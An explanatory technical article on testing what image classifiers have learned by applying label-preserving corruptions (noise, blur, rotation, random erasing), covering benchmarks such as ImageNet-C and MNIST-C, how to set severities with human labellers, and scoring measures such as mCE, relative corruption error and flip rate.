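# Testing what an image classifier has learned with corruptions that leave the label unchanged

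## What the test is and what it is meant to show

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "bicycle". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, so nobody writes the labelling rule by hand. A training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its labels agree with the ones people gave to a large set of example images. The resulting rule is hard to work out from those numbers. Corruption testing examines the rule indirectly. Testers change the test images in ways that would not alter the label a person gives, such as adding some blur or noise, rotating the image, or removing a patch, and count how often the classifier still gives the right label.

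The test concerns a classifier's features, which are the properties of the input that it computes and uses to predict the label. In a photograph of a dog, these could include the outline of the ears, the texture of the fur, or the green of the lawn behind the animal. A general feature still predicts the label when incidental properties of the images change, while a surface feature does so only as long as incidental statistics of the training data hold. Lawn green, for example, is a surface feature if it predicts "dog" only because most dogs in the collection stand on lawns.

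### Why ordinary test accuracy leaves the question open

The usual check on a classifier is a held-out test set, which consists of labelled images not used in training. Modas (2022) notes in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that researchers typically assume these images come from the same distribution as the training data, meaning the same kinds of image in the same proportions. Splitting one collection at random achieves this. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on uncorrupted test images, then reveals when a classifier has merely memorised its examples, but not when it relies on surface features, because incidental regularities in the training images also appear in the test images.

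In a toy experiment described in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. At least three features therefore separated the classes: shape, the number of white pixels, and location. All three also work on held-out images with the same layout, so the score on those images doesn't show which one the network uses. When the researchers broke the link between location and class, the network fell to random guessing because it had learned to go by location, which they call a shortcut.

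In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) explain that a network can do well on unseen images either by capturing high-level abstractions or by fitting superficial cues that the training and test sets share. Such cues are nearly always available because natural images have strong statistical regularities in common. Jo and Bengio argue that separating the two explanations requires a transformation of the dataset that gives the images qualitatively different surface statistics but leaves the objects almost exactly as recognisable to people.

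### Label-invariant corruptions

Write *y*(*x*) for the correct label of an image *x*, and let *t* be a transformation that turns an image into a changed image. Then *t* is a label-invariant corruption on a set of images if

*y*(*t*(*x*)) = *y*(*x*) for every image *x* in the set.

A corruption that leaves the label unchanged is also called a label-preserving transformation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation*, call operations such as rotation and horizontal flipping "label-invariant", and they define the term exactly for linear regression, where the label is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. In their example, the weights are (1, −1/2, 1/2) and every input has the form (*a*, *b*, 0), so the label is *a* − *b*/2. A quarter-turn about the first axis moves the input to (*a*, 0, −*b*). The label is still *a*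 − *b*/2, so the rotation is label-invariant on these inputs.

The same example shows how a corruption test can find an error that ordinary testing would miss, however many test points one collected. Suppose a model is trained only on inputs whose third coordinate is zero. The data do not determine the third weight, so a model with weights (1, −1/2, 0) is perfect on every held-out point of that form. When the points are rotated, the model returns *a* instead of the correct answer, *a* − *b*/2.

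P(X) describes how often each image occurs, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each label is for a given image. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a classifier's training data and that of the data it is later used on. A label-invariant corruption should change P(X) but leave P(Y|X) the same. For example, blurred dogs may be rare in the training data but common in the corrupted data. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) treats blur, noise and similar damage as covariate shift.

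Whether a corruption such as blur is label-invariant depends on its severity (the strength setting, such as the width of the blur or the angle of a rotation) and on the classes that the classifier has to tell apart. If a blur is so strong that a dog and a wolf become the same grey smear, no single label for the smear can be correct for both, and P(Y|X) has changed.

### From one corrupted image to a claim about features

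Take a photograph of a dog standing on a lawn and make four damaged copies.

- Gaussian blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Whiskers and fur texture disappear; the colours and the rough outline remain.
- Gaussian noise adds a random number to each pixel. It swamps the fine texture and leaves large shapes visible.
- A rotation by 30 degrees keeps the texture and the proportions of the body, but the legs no longer point down.
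- A grey square over the head removes the eyes, ears and muzzle and leaves everything else alone.

At moderate severity a person answers "dog" every time. The reasoning from the classifier's answers to its features then runs as follows:

1. The correct label is the same before and after the corruption.
2. The corruption disturbs some cues and spares others.
3. A classifier that now fails relied on the disturbed cues.
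4. A classifier that still succeeds did not need them.

By this reasoning, a classifier that recognises the rotated dog but not the blurred one seems to depend on fine texture. Dodge and Karam (2016) report a similar case in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*. Their network correctly labelled a photograph "Persian cat", but labelled it "toy poodle" with a slight blur and "chow-chow" with some noise. They suggested that blur removes textures the network may rely on. They were right to offer this only as a possible explanation, because every step in the list rests on a premise that can be false.

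The test requires evidence that the corruption leaves the label unchanged, meaning that people can still recognise the image at the severity used. Dodge and Karam write that images with noise of standard deviation 90 remain easy for people, while their networks averaged below 20% accuracy at that level, but they tested only the networks. Training a network further on corrupted images can provide indirect evidence. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) applied a heavy defocus blur to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The share of images for which the network VGG-16 had the correct label among its top five guesses fell from 90.88% to 60.97%. After a short round of further training on a mixture of sharp and blurred images, the network reached 87.01% on the blurred ones, so most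 of the information needed for the label was still in the images.

Interpreting the test requires knowing which cues a corruption changed, and corruptions rarely change only one. Blur weakens outlines as well as texture, and rotating a photograph usually leaves blank corners. Corruptions also add new patterns to an image. Dodge and Karam found that noise activated many of the filters in VGG-16's first layer, which respond to fine detail. A network may therefore misclassify a noisy image because of the patterns the noise added rather than the detail it hid.

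A network can fail on a corrupted image for reasons other than the loss of cues it relied on. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network using means and variances recorded during training. Corrupted images produce signals with different means and variances, so the rescaling goes wrong and affects every later layer. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) includes a corrupted image that a network labels correctly once these statistics are corrected, without any retraining of the weights. In such a case the network could still get the label from what the corruption had spared, so the original failure was poor evidence that it relied on what the corruption removed.

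**The pass is not due to training on similar corruptions.** A classifier may pass because its training data already contained the tested corruption or one like it, which is called exposure here. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) notes that training on randomly altered copies of the images strongly encourages a model to use features that those alterations leave unchanged. The effect can be narrow. Geirhos, Temme and Rauber (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that networks trained on one type of distortion beat people on exactly that type but did extremely badly on others. The retrained VGG-16's score of 87.01% reflects exposure, so it is not evidence that the original network had features that withstand blur.

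Success shows that the classifier did not need the disturbed cues, but not that it uses general features, which is the conclusion people usually want. In the earlier example of the dog on the lawn, moderate blur, noise and rotation all leave the lawn green, and the grey square covers only the dog's head. A classifier that answers "dog" whenever it finds enough green would therefore pass all four tests.

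Researchers still use the inference, sometimes in altered form. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) examines networks that can tell which of several large collections an image came from. The networks might have been relying on low-level signatures, faint traces of how each collection was made, so the authors ran the task on corrupted images. Accuracy was 77.3% with moderate noise and 75.1% with stronger noise, and 80.9% and 78.1% under two strengths of blur. The authors concluded that the networks use more than low-level signatures. Because the task itself ran on corrupted images, the result is mainly evidence about whether the collections can be told apart without fine detail, not about whether a network trained on clean images depends on that detail.

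### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack searches for a change to an input, within a fixed size limit, that makes a particular classifier give a wrong answer. The change is often invisible to people. The attacker fits it to the classifier under test, whereas a blur or rotation is chosen in advance. Good accuracy on ordinary test images does not rule out this weakness either. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a classifier can reach that accuracy using features that such small changes can overturn.

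### Where the test came from

The early studies tested classifiers on flawed photographs for a practical reason. Cameras shake and lenses go out of focus, but research collections contain mostly good photographs because people upload their better ones. In 2016, Dodge and Karam tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class, under blur, noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of image compression. All four networks were sensitive to blur and noise, but compression hardly mattered until the quality became very low. Vasiljevic and colleagues tested defocus, motion blur and camera shake the same year.

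In 2017 researchers began to shift their focus from image quality to what the networks had learned. Jo and Bengio built test sets for that purpose by removing part of the frequency content of each image. Others compared networks with people. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) estimated how strong a distortion has to be before accuracy drops to 50%, and found that people tolerated stronger distortions than the three networks in the study. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues extended the comparison to twelve kinds of degradation and about 83,000 human trials. People were more robust on nearly all of them, and the errors of people and networks became less alike as the images got worse.

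By then each group had its own corruptions and severities, so their figures were hard to compare. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced a fixed public set, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five severities to the ImageNet validation images. They wanted to stop researchers from changing the test or picking favourable results, and they discouraged training on the test corruptions. Their first results covered networks from AlexNet (2012) to the ResNets (2015). Accuracy on corrupted images had risen over those years, but mostly because accuracy on all images had risen, and the drop in accuracy caused by corruption had barely changed.

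## Choosing corruptions that leave the label unchanged

Noise, blur, rotation and erasing differ in the cues they disturb, what they add to the image, and how strong they can be before people stop giving the original label.

### Noise and blur

Let *x*(*u*, *v*) be the value of the pixel in column *u* and row *v*, from 0 for black to 255 for full brightness. (A colour image has three such values per pixel.) With Gaussian noise, the new value, clipped to the allowed range, is

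*x*′(*u*, *v*) = clip(*x*(*u*, *v*) + *σε*(*u*, *v*), 0, 255)

Each *ε* is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so *σ* sets the severity. Noise hides differences between neighbouring pixels that are small compared with *σ*, so fur and fabric textures and faint edges are the first details to disappear. Large shapes stay visible because the errors average out over an area. Ignoring clipping, the mean of *n* pixels is off by about *σ*/√*n*. At *σ* = 40, a single pixel is typically off by 40 levels, but the mean of a 10-by-10 block is off by only about 4.

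Noise adds fine, high-contrast grain. Clipping also makes it brighten black areas. A black pixel can't get any darker, so half of the random draws leave it unchanged and the other half brighten it, which raises its expected value by about 0.4*σ*. At *σ* = 40, a black background becomes 16 levels brighter on average. This hardly matters in a daylight photograph, but it affects most of an image of a white digit on black.

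For Gaussian blur, the weighted average is

*x*′(*u*, *v*) = Σ *w*(*i*, *j*) *x*(*u* + *i*, *v* + *j*), with *w*(*i*, *j*) proportional to exp(−(*i*² + *j*²)/2*b*²)

The weights add up to 1, and the width *b*, in pixels, sets the severity. Finer details lose more contrast. Stripes that repeat every *p* pixels keep a fraction exp(−2π²*b*²/*p*²) of their contrast. With *b* = 2, this is less than 1% for stripes that repeat every 4 pixels and 82% for stripes that repeat every 20 pixels.

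Unlike noise, blur adds no fine detail, so a failure under blur is somewhat easier to interpret. But blur turns sharp edges into gradual transitions and mixes an object's colour with the background along its outline. Its effect also depends on the image's resolution, because *b* is in pixels. A blur with *b* = 2 barely softens a dog that fills a photograph 224 pixels wide, but it smears the strokes of a digit 20 pixels tall.

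### Rotation

To rotate an image by an angle *θ*, a program goes through the pixels of the new image one by one. For the pixel at (*u*, *v*), measured from the centre, it looks up the old image at the point

(*u* cos *θ* + *v* sin *θ*, −*u* sin *θ* + *v* cos *θ*)

with the signs depending on the direction of the turn. The point usually falls between pixels, so the program interpolates from the nearest ones, which softens the image slightly. The original corners fall outside the frame.

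The corners of the rotated image fall outside the original, so they have no pixels to copy. For a square image and an angle between 0 and 90 degrees, the blank share of the frame is 1 − 2/(1 + sin *θ* + cos *θ*), or 7% at 10 degrees and 15% at 30 degrees. Many programs fill these triangles with black, which creates four long straight edges that most photographs lack. To rule out these edges as the cause of a failure, a tester can black out the same corners of the unrotated image and test that too, or crop both versions to the largest central disc, which stays filled at every angle.

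### Random erasing

Random erasing began as a way of varying training images. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, give the following procedure:

1. With probability 1 − *p*, leave the image as it is.
2. Otherwise, draw an area fraction between *s*ₗ and *s*ₕ and multiply it by the area of the image to get the patch area *S*ₑ.
3. Draw an aspect ratio *r*ₑ between *r*₁ and *r*₂. The patch is √(*S*ₑ*r*ₑ) high and √(*S*ₑ/*r*ₑ) wide.
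4. Draw a random point in the image as the patch's top left corner. If the patch would stick out of the image, go back to step 2.
5. Fill the patch with random values between 0 and 255.

Their default settings are *p* = 0.5, an area fraction from 0.02 to 0.4, and an aspect ratio from 0.3 to about 3.3 (1/0.3). In a 224 by 224 pixel image, an area fraction of 0.1 and an aspect ratio of 2 give a patch about 100 pixels high and 50 wide.

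Two of these settings need changing for a test. With *p* = 0.5, about half of the test images would stay clean and the score would mix two conditions, so *p* should be 1. The area fraction sets the severity of the corruption, so it should take a few fixed values instead of a random one. Because step 4 keeps patches inside the frame, they cover the centre of the image, where photographers tend to put the subject, more often than the corners. *Survey* (2021), a review of augmentation methods, notes that a similar method, Cutout, lets part of the patch fall outside the image. The same review describes Hide and Seek, which divides the image into a grid and switches off cells at random, spreading the damage over many small areas.

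The fill determines what the patch adds to the image. Zhong and colleagues compared four fills for training: random values, the average ImageNet colour, black, and white. Random values and the average colour worked about equally well, and better than black or white. One advantage of the average colour for testing is that it adds only a flat area with four straight edges. A patch of random values adds a block of noise, so a classifier that fails on it may be sensitive to the noise rather than to the missing part of the image.

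### What the ready-made sets contain

Testers can also take their corruptions from a public set. The 15 types in ImageNet-C, the benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the random arrival of light) and impulse noise (isolated wrong pixels, as bit errors cause).
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
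- Digital: contrast, elastic transformation (stretching small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

Applying each corruption at the five severities gives 75 corrupted versions of every image. Where possible, the corruption also varies from image to image, so no two photographs get the same fog. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image in the Gaussian noise set also has a little compression damage.

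Of the four operations described above, only Gaussian noise is among the 15 types. Hendrycks and Dietterich put Gaussian blur in a small extra set meant for tuning, and rotation in the companion benchmark ImageNet-P, where the image changes in small steps over more than 30 frames. Neither benchmark includes an erased rectangle. A good score on ImageNet-C therefore doesn't directly measure how well a classifier handles rotation or missing parts. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *Larger is not Better*, list several successors, including ImageNet-3DCC, which uses the scene's three-dimensional geometry to make effects such as fog and focus more realistic.

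For handwritten digits there is MNIST-C, based on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images of the digits 0 to 9. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, started from 31 corruptions and kept 15. They had four criteria:

- Non-triviality: the corruption lowers the accuracy of various models.
- Semantic invariance: a person still sees the same digit.
- Realism: a model could plausibly meet the corruption in use.
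- Breadth: the set covers many kinds of damage, without near-duplicates in appearance or in their effect on models.

The final set includes shifts, rotation, shear, stripes, zigzag lines and an edge detector that reduces the digit to its outline. A simple network that scored 99.22% on clean digits averaged 91.21% on the corrupted ones. Its accuracy was still 98.26% with shot noise, but fell to 93.73% with rotation, 67.17% on the outlines and 56.33% on shifted digits.

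A test of features needs semantic invariance. Non-triviality is more of a problem, because Mu and Gilmer tuned the severity of each corruption until it exposed weaknesses in current networks. Their average therefore shows that harmless-looking changes can break a network, but not how often an arbitrary harmless change would. Realism matters for predicting how a classifier will perform on images from a bad camera, but much less for finding out whether it uses outlines, because an artificial image containing only outlines may be the best test of that.

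It is hard to tell how varied a set of corruptions is from their names alone. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) classifies each corruption by the stage of image formation at which it arises and by its visible effect. The four stages are the environment, the sensor and optics, the processing or compression of the image, and its transfer through the system. Combining stage and effect gives twelve groups. Noise and blur both belong to the sensor and optics but form separate groups. Rotation counts as a geometric distortion introduced in processing, and occlusion belongs mainly to the environment.

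The grouping makes it easier to spot similar corruptions. Gaussian, shot and impulse noise are all in one group, so a classifier that fails on all three doesn't necessarily have three separate weaknesses. But the groups follow the physics of cameras, and corruptions in the same group can disturb different cues. For example, motion blur smears detail in one direction and keeps some edges sharp, while defocus softens edges in every direction. When testing for features, it helps to record both the group each corruption belongs to and the suspected cue it removes.

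### Where the label does not survive

A handwritten 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so a classifier that answers "9" is right, but the scorer marks it wrong. A 0 or an 8 keeps its label under the same rotation, so an average over all ten digits would partly hide the problem. Rotation can be a valid corruption in other cases, since a photograph of a dog turned by 180 degrees still shows a dog, and a 6 turned by 15 degrees is still a 6. Testers therefore have to check, class by class, whether a corruption preserves the label.

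Erasing part of an image can remove the labelled object entirely. Zhong and colleagues place the patch anywhere in the image because classification datasets generally don't record where the object is. At their largest setting, the patch covers 40% of the area, so a square patch is 63% as wide as a square image. Wherever it lands, it completely covers a small object in the centre that is no more than a quarter as wide as the image. If the object was a dog, only an empty lawn may remain. A classifier that still outputs "dog" has probably relied on the background, but the usual scoring counts its answer as correct.

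For object detection, where the training data include a box around each object, Zhong and colleagues also tried placing patches inside the boxes. A tester who has such boxes can use them to limit how much of each object the patches cover.

Ordinary corruptions can also obscure the object at strong settings. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severities in ImageNet-C as running from negligible to "pulverizing". *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a network's internal representation of an image, uses ImageNet-C for one part. It leaves out severity 5 because the damage often obscured the object so badly that classification was no longer practical. CLIP, one of the networks used, also lost the most accuracy at that severity. The paper supports the exclusion with example images rather than a measurement of human accuracy, so it is a reason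 to check severity 5 before using it, but not proof that every corruption type is unusable there.

### Setting the severity

Severity levels in existing software are a poor guide to how much a corruption changes an image. Becker and colleagues measured the change at each level, using photographs from COCO, a standard object-detection dataset. One of their measures was LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two images look, where higher means more different. Two programs offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5. Level 3 scored 0.402 in the ImageNet-C version and 0.161 in a version written for research on image quality, which is slightly less than ImageNet-C's level 1 (0.171).

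Levels can even be out of order. In the ImageNet-C family, the elastic transformation scored 0.511 at level 2 and 0.207 at level 3, and the change in colour saturation was weaker at level 3 than at level 1. An accuracy curve that rises from level 2 to level 3 may therefore have nothing to do with the classifier. Testers should report the actual parameter, such as *σ* or the angle, and the software they used.

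Measures of image difference can expose such irregularities, but they don't show whether the label still applies. PSNR, another of the measures, depends only on the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, and a lower value means a larger difference. The elastic transformation moves pixels out of place, so its PSNR was lower at every level than that of the strongest Gaussian blur. Rotation lowers PSNR for the same reason. Becker and colleagues say that their measurements describe the distortion and do not predict how hard the task becomes.

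People have to judge whether a corrupted image still fits its label. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on the same degraded images, and the human experiment for the later benchmark LAION-C did the same. A small version of such an experiment is enough to set a severity. The tester picks about five candidate severities for each corruption, from barely visible to clearly too strong, and a sample of images from every class. Labellers choose from the same list of labels as the classifier and may also answer "cannot tell". Each labeller sees a given photograph only once, at one severity, because someone who has seen the sharp version may recognise the blurred one from memory.

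The labellers should also see clean images. Their accuracy on those is the right baseline for judging their accuracy on corrupted images, since people make mistakes even on clean images, particularly with lists like ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For such a list, it is often better to merge the classes into broad ones such as "dog" and "bird" for both the people and the classifier. The accepted severity then applies only to the merged classes.

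A reasonable rule is to accept the highest severity at which human accuracy stays within a margin fixed in advance, such as two percentage points, of human accuracy on clean images. The sample has to be large enough to detect a difference of that size. If people get 190 of 200 images right, their accuracy is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 97%. With 1,000 independent answers each for the clean and corrupted images, and accuracy near 97%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 1.5 points either way.

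Many projects lack the resources for this and run only a pilot. Mu and Gilmer checked their digits by visual inspection, and report that most of the network's errors were on images that a person would find easy. That is encouraging, but the remaining errors may be due to the images themselves. They also trained the network further on each corruption separately, and it then scored 99.13% on rotated digits, 99.07% on shifted ones and 99.11% on outlines. As with the retrained VGG-16, this is evidence that the information was still in the images, but not that people could see it, because a network can use traces that are invisible to people.

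A pilot can also include a classifier, to find severities at which its scores fall between chance and the clean level, though human accuracy still sets the upper limit on severity. This classifier should be different from the ones under test and run on images that won't appear in the final test. Otherwise the tester is choosing severities at which the tested model happens to fail, then reporting the failure as a finding.

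### Images on which people fail

Even at a well-chosen severity, people will misread some images. If several labellers have judged every test image, the tester can drop those that most of them got wrong, using a rule fixed before running the classifier. A single wrong answer may be a slip, so it shouldn't be enough to exclude an image. The tester also has to drop the clean version of each excluded image, so that the clean and corrupted scores cover the same photographs.

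Dropping images makes the test easier, especially at high severities, where more are dropped. A classifier could then appear to improve between two severities only because the hardest photographs were dropped. The tester can avoid this by comparing severities only on images that people can read at every severity. The tester should also report how many images were dropped from each class, and the score with none dropped. If one class loses far more images than the others, as the 6s and 9s would under large rotations, it is better to change the corruption.

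Some images fail because their original label was wrong. Zaigrajew and colleagues considered the MetaShift dataset but rejected it after finding pictures labelled as cats or dogs that showed neither. Images that people misread even when uncorrupted should be left out of both scores.

More often, people have judged only a sample of the images, so nobody knows which of the others are unreadable. Human accuracy on the sample is then the reference for the whole set. If people reach 90% at some severity, a classifier's accuracy of 88% is little evidence of a weakness, even if its accuracy on clean images was much higher.

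### A worked choice for digits and for photographs

The table gives starting values for a pilot with two hypothetical classifiers. One sorts MNIST digits, which measure 28 by 28 pixels, and the other sorts photographs of 224 by 224 pixels into ten broad classes such as dog, bird and bicycle. The values are not tested limits, and some may need to be lowered after human labellers check the corrupted images.

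| Corruption | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | *σ* = 20, 40, 60 | *σ* = 20, 40, 60 |
| Gaussian blur | *b* = 0.5, 1, 1.5 pixels | *b* = 1, 2, 4 pixels |
| Rotation | 10, 20, 30 degrees either way, black corners | 10, 20, 30 degrees either way, cut to the central disc |
| Random erasing | 2%, 5%, 10% of the area, mid-grey fill | 5%, 10%, 20% of the area, average-colour fill, at most half of the object hidden |

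For the digits, rotation is the cleanest of the four corruptions, because the black corners it adds blend into the black background. The angles stay far below 180 degrees, but labellers should still check for slanted 1s and 7s. Blur can close the gaps in a 3 until it looks like an 8. Noise brightens the background through clipping, so the tester should also test the classifier on clean digits with the background raised by 0.4*σ*. If accuracy falls on these digits too, the grain is not the only cause of the drop under noise.

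Erasing needs the most care with digits. A black patch over the left side of an 8 leaves a convincing 3, and a person can't tell that anything is missing. A mid-grey patch shows where something is hidden, but a patch covering 10% of the image is about 9 pixels square, large enough to hide the one stroke that distinguishes two digits.

The patches can be larger on the photographs because a dog has more identifying parts than a digit. Limiting how much of the object is hidden requires a box around each object, which someone may have to draw. The corruptions in the table can still fail to reveal a classifier that relies on the green of the lawn. Converting the photographs to grey removes that colour. Comparing the score for patches placed only on the background with the score for patches of equal area on the object tests whether the classifier relies on the rest of the lawn. Both sets of patches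 have the same straight edges and flat fill, so any difference between the two scores comes from what the patches cover.

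## Turning predictions on corrupted images into scores

A corruption test produces one prediction for each corrupted image. Several sensible methods can condense those predictions into a score, and different methods can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Accuracy for each corruption and severity

Suppose a classifier *f* labels *n* test images after corruption *c* at severity *s*. Its accuracy and error are

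*A*(*f*, *c*, *s*) = (number of correct labels)/*n*

*E*(*f*, *c*, *s*) = 1 − *A*(*f*, *c*, *s*)

*E*₀(*f*) is model *f*'s error on the clean versions of the same images. Testing each model on four corruptions at three severities gives twelve accuracies, plus one for the clean images.

This table is the best evidence about features, because each entry covers one kind of corruption at a known severity. Averaging over severities hides the severity at which accuracy starts to fall. Suppose two classifiers both score 95% on clean images. At three increasing severities of blur, one scores 90%, 90% and 30%, and the other scores 70% at all three. Both average 70%, but only the second has trouble with slight blur.

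The mean of the whole table estimates corruption robustness, which Hendrycks and Dietterich define as the expected accuracy when corruptions occur as often as they do in the real world. A plain mean gives every type and severity the same weight, which only roughly matches those frequencies. The mean also differs from a worst-case score, which counts only the most damaging change to each image.

### Corruption error and its mean

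Some corruptions are harder than others. Averaged over the five severities in ImageNet-C, AlexNet's error is 92.3% with impulse noise but 56.5% with changed brightness. To make the types more comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error by that of a baseline model *g*, for which they use AlexNet. The result is the corruption error:

CE(*f*, *c*) = Σₛ *E*(*f*, *c*, *s*) / Σₛ *E*(*g*, *c*, *s*)

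Both sums run over the severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, averages this over the *C* corruption types (15 in ImageNet-C):

mCE(*f*) = (1/*C*) Σ CE(*f*, *c*)

Corruption error is a percentage of the baseline's error rate, so 100% means as many errors as the baseline, and lower is better. In the 2019 results, ResNet-50 had a corruption error of 80% for Gaussian noise. The baseline, AlexNet, had an error rate of 88.6% on those images, so ResNet-50 mislabelled about 71% of them. ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) was 76.7%. Researchers still use the measure. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists the same 76.7% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ConvNeXt-base, a newer network with a more elaborate training procedure.

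Dividing by the baseline also changes how much each corruption counts. Ten extra points of error raise the corruption error by about 18 points for brightness but only 11 for impulse noise, because AlexNet made fewer errors on brightness.

mCE can be computed against any baseline classifier, even a hypothetical one that is always wrong. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses this always-wrong baseline, which makes mCE a plain average error, and averages over 19 corruptions. Its mCE figures are therefore not comparable with those that use AlexNet as the baseline. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the plain average and the AlexNet version, and notes that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways.

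### Relative corruption error

A model can have a low corruption error simply because it makes few errors on any images. Relative corruption error subtracts the clean error first:

Relative CE(*f*, *c*) = Σₛ [*E*(*f*, *c*, *s*) − *E*₀(*f*)] / Σₛ [*E*(*g*, *c*, *s*) − *E*₀(*g*)]

Relative mCE(*f*) = (1/*C*) Σ Relative CE(*f*, *c*)

The square brackets show that the clean error is subtracted at every severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich print the formula without them, so a reader could subtract it only once. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) includes the brackets, and the original results agree with that version. With Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rose from 23.9% to about 70.9%, and AlexNet's from 43.5% to 88.6%. The ratio of the increases is 47.0/45.1, or 104%, which matches the published value. Subtracting the clean error only once would give 83%.

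ResNet-50's relative mCE was 105.0%, so it lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did, even though its mCE was much lower.

The subtraction can make the denominator small. JPEG compression raised AlexNet's error by only 17.2 points, so SqueezeNet's increase of about 39 points gave it a relative corruption error of 229%. A few corruptions that hardly affected the baseline can therefore dominate the relative mCE.

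The name "relative corruption error" is also ambiguous. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), a study of microscope images of tissue, defines it as the mean error on corrupted images divided by the error on clean images, with no baseline model.

### An invented case with two models

The following figures are invented. They describe one corruption at one severity.

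| | Clean error | Corrupted error | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Model A | 5% | 25% | 25/60 = 41.7% | (25 − 5)/(60 − 20) = 50% |
| Model B | 12% | 26% | 26/60 = 43.3% | (26 − 12)/(60 − 20) = 35% |

Corruption error shows which model makes fewer mistakes on images damaged in this way. Here A does slightly better, so it is the better choice for classifying such images if the difference is real. Relative corruption error measures how much accuracy each model loses because of the damage, compared with the baseline. A loses 20 points and B loses 14, so A is more sensitive to whatever the corruption changed.

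The relative score is a closer measure of which features a model relies on, but it can make a poor model look good. A third invented model with 70% clean error and 72% corrupted error would have a relative corruption error of 5%, the best of all, because it has little accuracy to lose. Clean accuracy should always appear beside the relative score.

A net loss also combines images the model newly gets wrong with images it newly gets right. Out of 100 clean images, A gets 95 right. The corruption turns between 20 and 25 of those into errors, or 21% to 26%, depending on how many of A's 5 clean errors it corrects. For B, the range is 14 to 26 images out of 88, or 16% to 30%. The ranges overlap, so the error rates alone don't show which model lost the larger share of its correct answers. To find out, the tester has to count each model's new errors using its predictions on individual images.

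### Consistency and the flip rate

Consistency is the share of images for which the prediction stays the same after corruption:

Consistency(*f*, *c*, *s*) = (number of images with the same prediction before and after)/*n*

This formula doesn't include the correct label, so a model can be consistently wrong. A program that labels every image "dog" has perfect consistency. A classifier that relies on green lawns to identify dogs may label a fox on a lawn "dog" both before and after a blur. High consistency is therefore no evidence that a model's predictions are right, or right for a good reason, although low consistency does show that the corruption changes them.

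Hendrycks and Dietterich measure a related quantity on the gradually changing sequences of ImageNet-P. Let *x*ᵢ(*j*) be frame *j* of sequence *i*, with *m* sequences of *n* frames each. For a kind of change *t*, the flip probability is

FP(*f*, *t*) = (1/(*m*(*n* − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[*f*(*x*ᵢ(*j*)) ≠ *f*(*x*ᵢ(*j* − 1))]

where *j* runs from 2 to *n*, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. For noise, each frame is a separate noisy copy of the original, so the comparison is with the clean first frame instead of the previous one. The flip rate divides by AlexNet's flip probability, and the mean flip rate, mFR, averages over the ten kinds of change:

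FR(*f*, *t*) = FP(*f*, *t*)/FP(AlexNet, *t*)

mFR(*f*) = (1/10) Σ FR(*f*, *t*)

As the image gradually changed in scale, the network ResNet-18 gave different answers for 15.6% of adjacent pairs of frames, compared with 23.5% for AlexNet. Dividing the first figure by the second gives ResNet-18 a flip rate of 66%.

Models can rank differently on accuracy and stability. ResNet-18 had a better mCE than the older VGG-19 (84.7% against 88.9%) but a worse mean flip rate (72.8% against 66.9%). Part of this difference may arise because the two benchmarks change images in different ways, and the changes in ImageNet-P are milder.

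### Effective invariance

Plain consistency treats a confident prediction and a near-guess alike. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, take confidence into account. A network usually outputs a probability for each class, and its confidence is the largest of these. If the confidence is *p* on the original image and *q* on the changed one, the effective invariance is

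EI = √(*pq*) if the predicted class is the same, and 0 otherwise.

If a model predicts "dog" twice, with confidence 0.9 and then 0.4, its score is 0.6. The score for a test set is the mean over its images.

Deng and colleagues computed this score for 150 ImageNet models, from older convolutional networks to large ones trained on extra data. They used rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which need no interpolation between pixels, and conversion to grey. They compared each model's score with its accuracy on the unchanged images of the same test set. The test sets were the ImageNet validation images and seven collections that differ from them, including sketches and artistic renditions.

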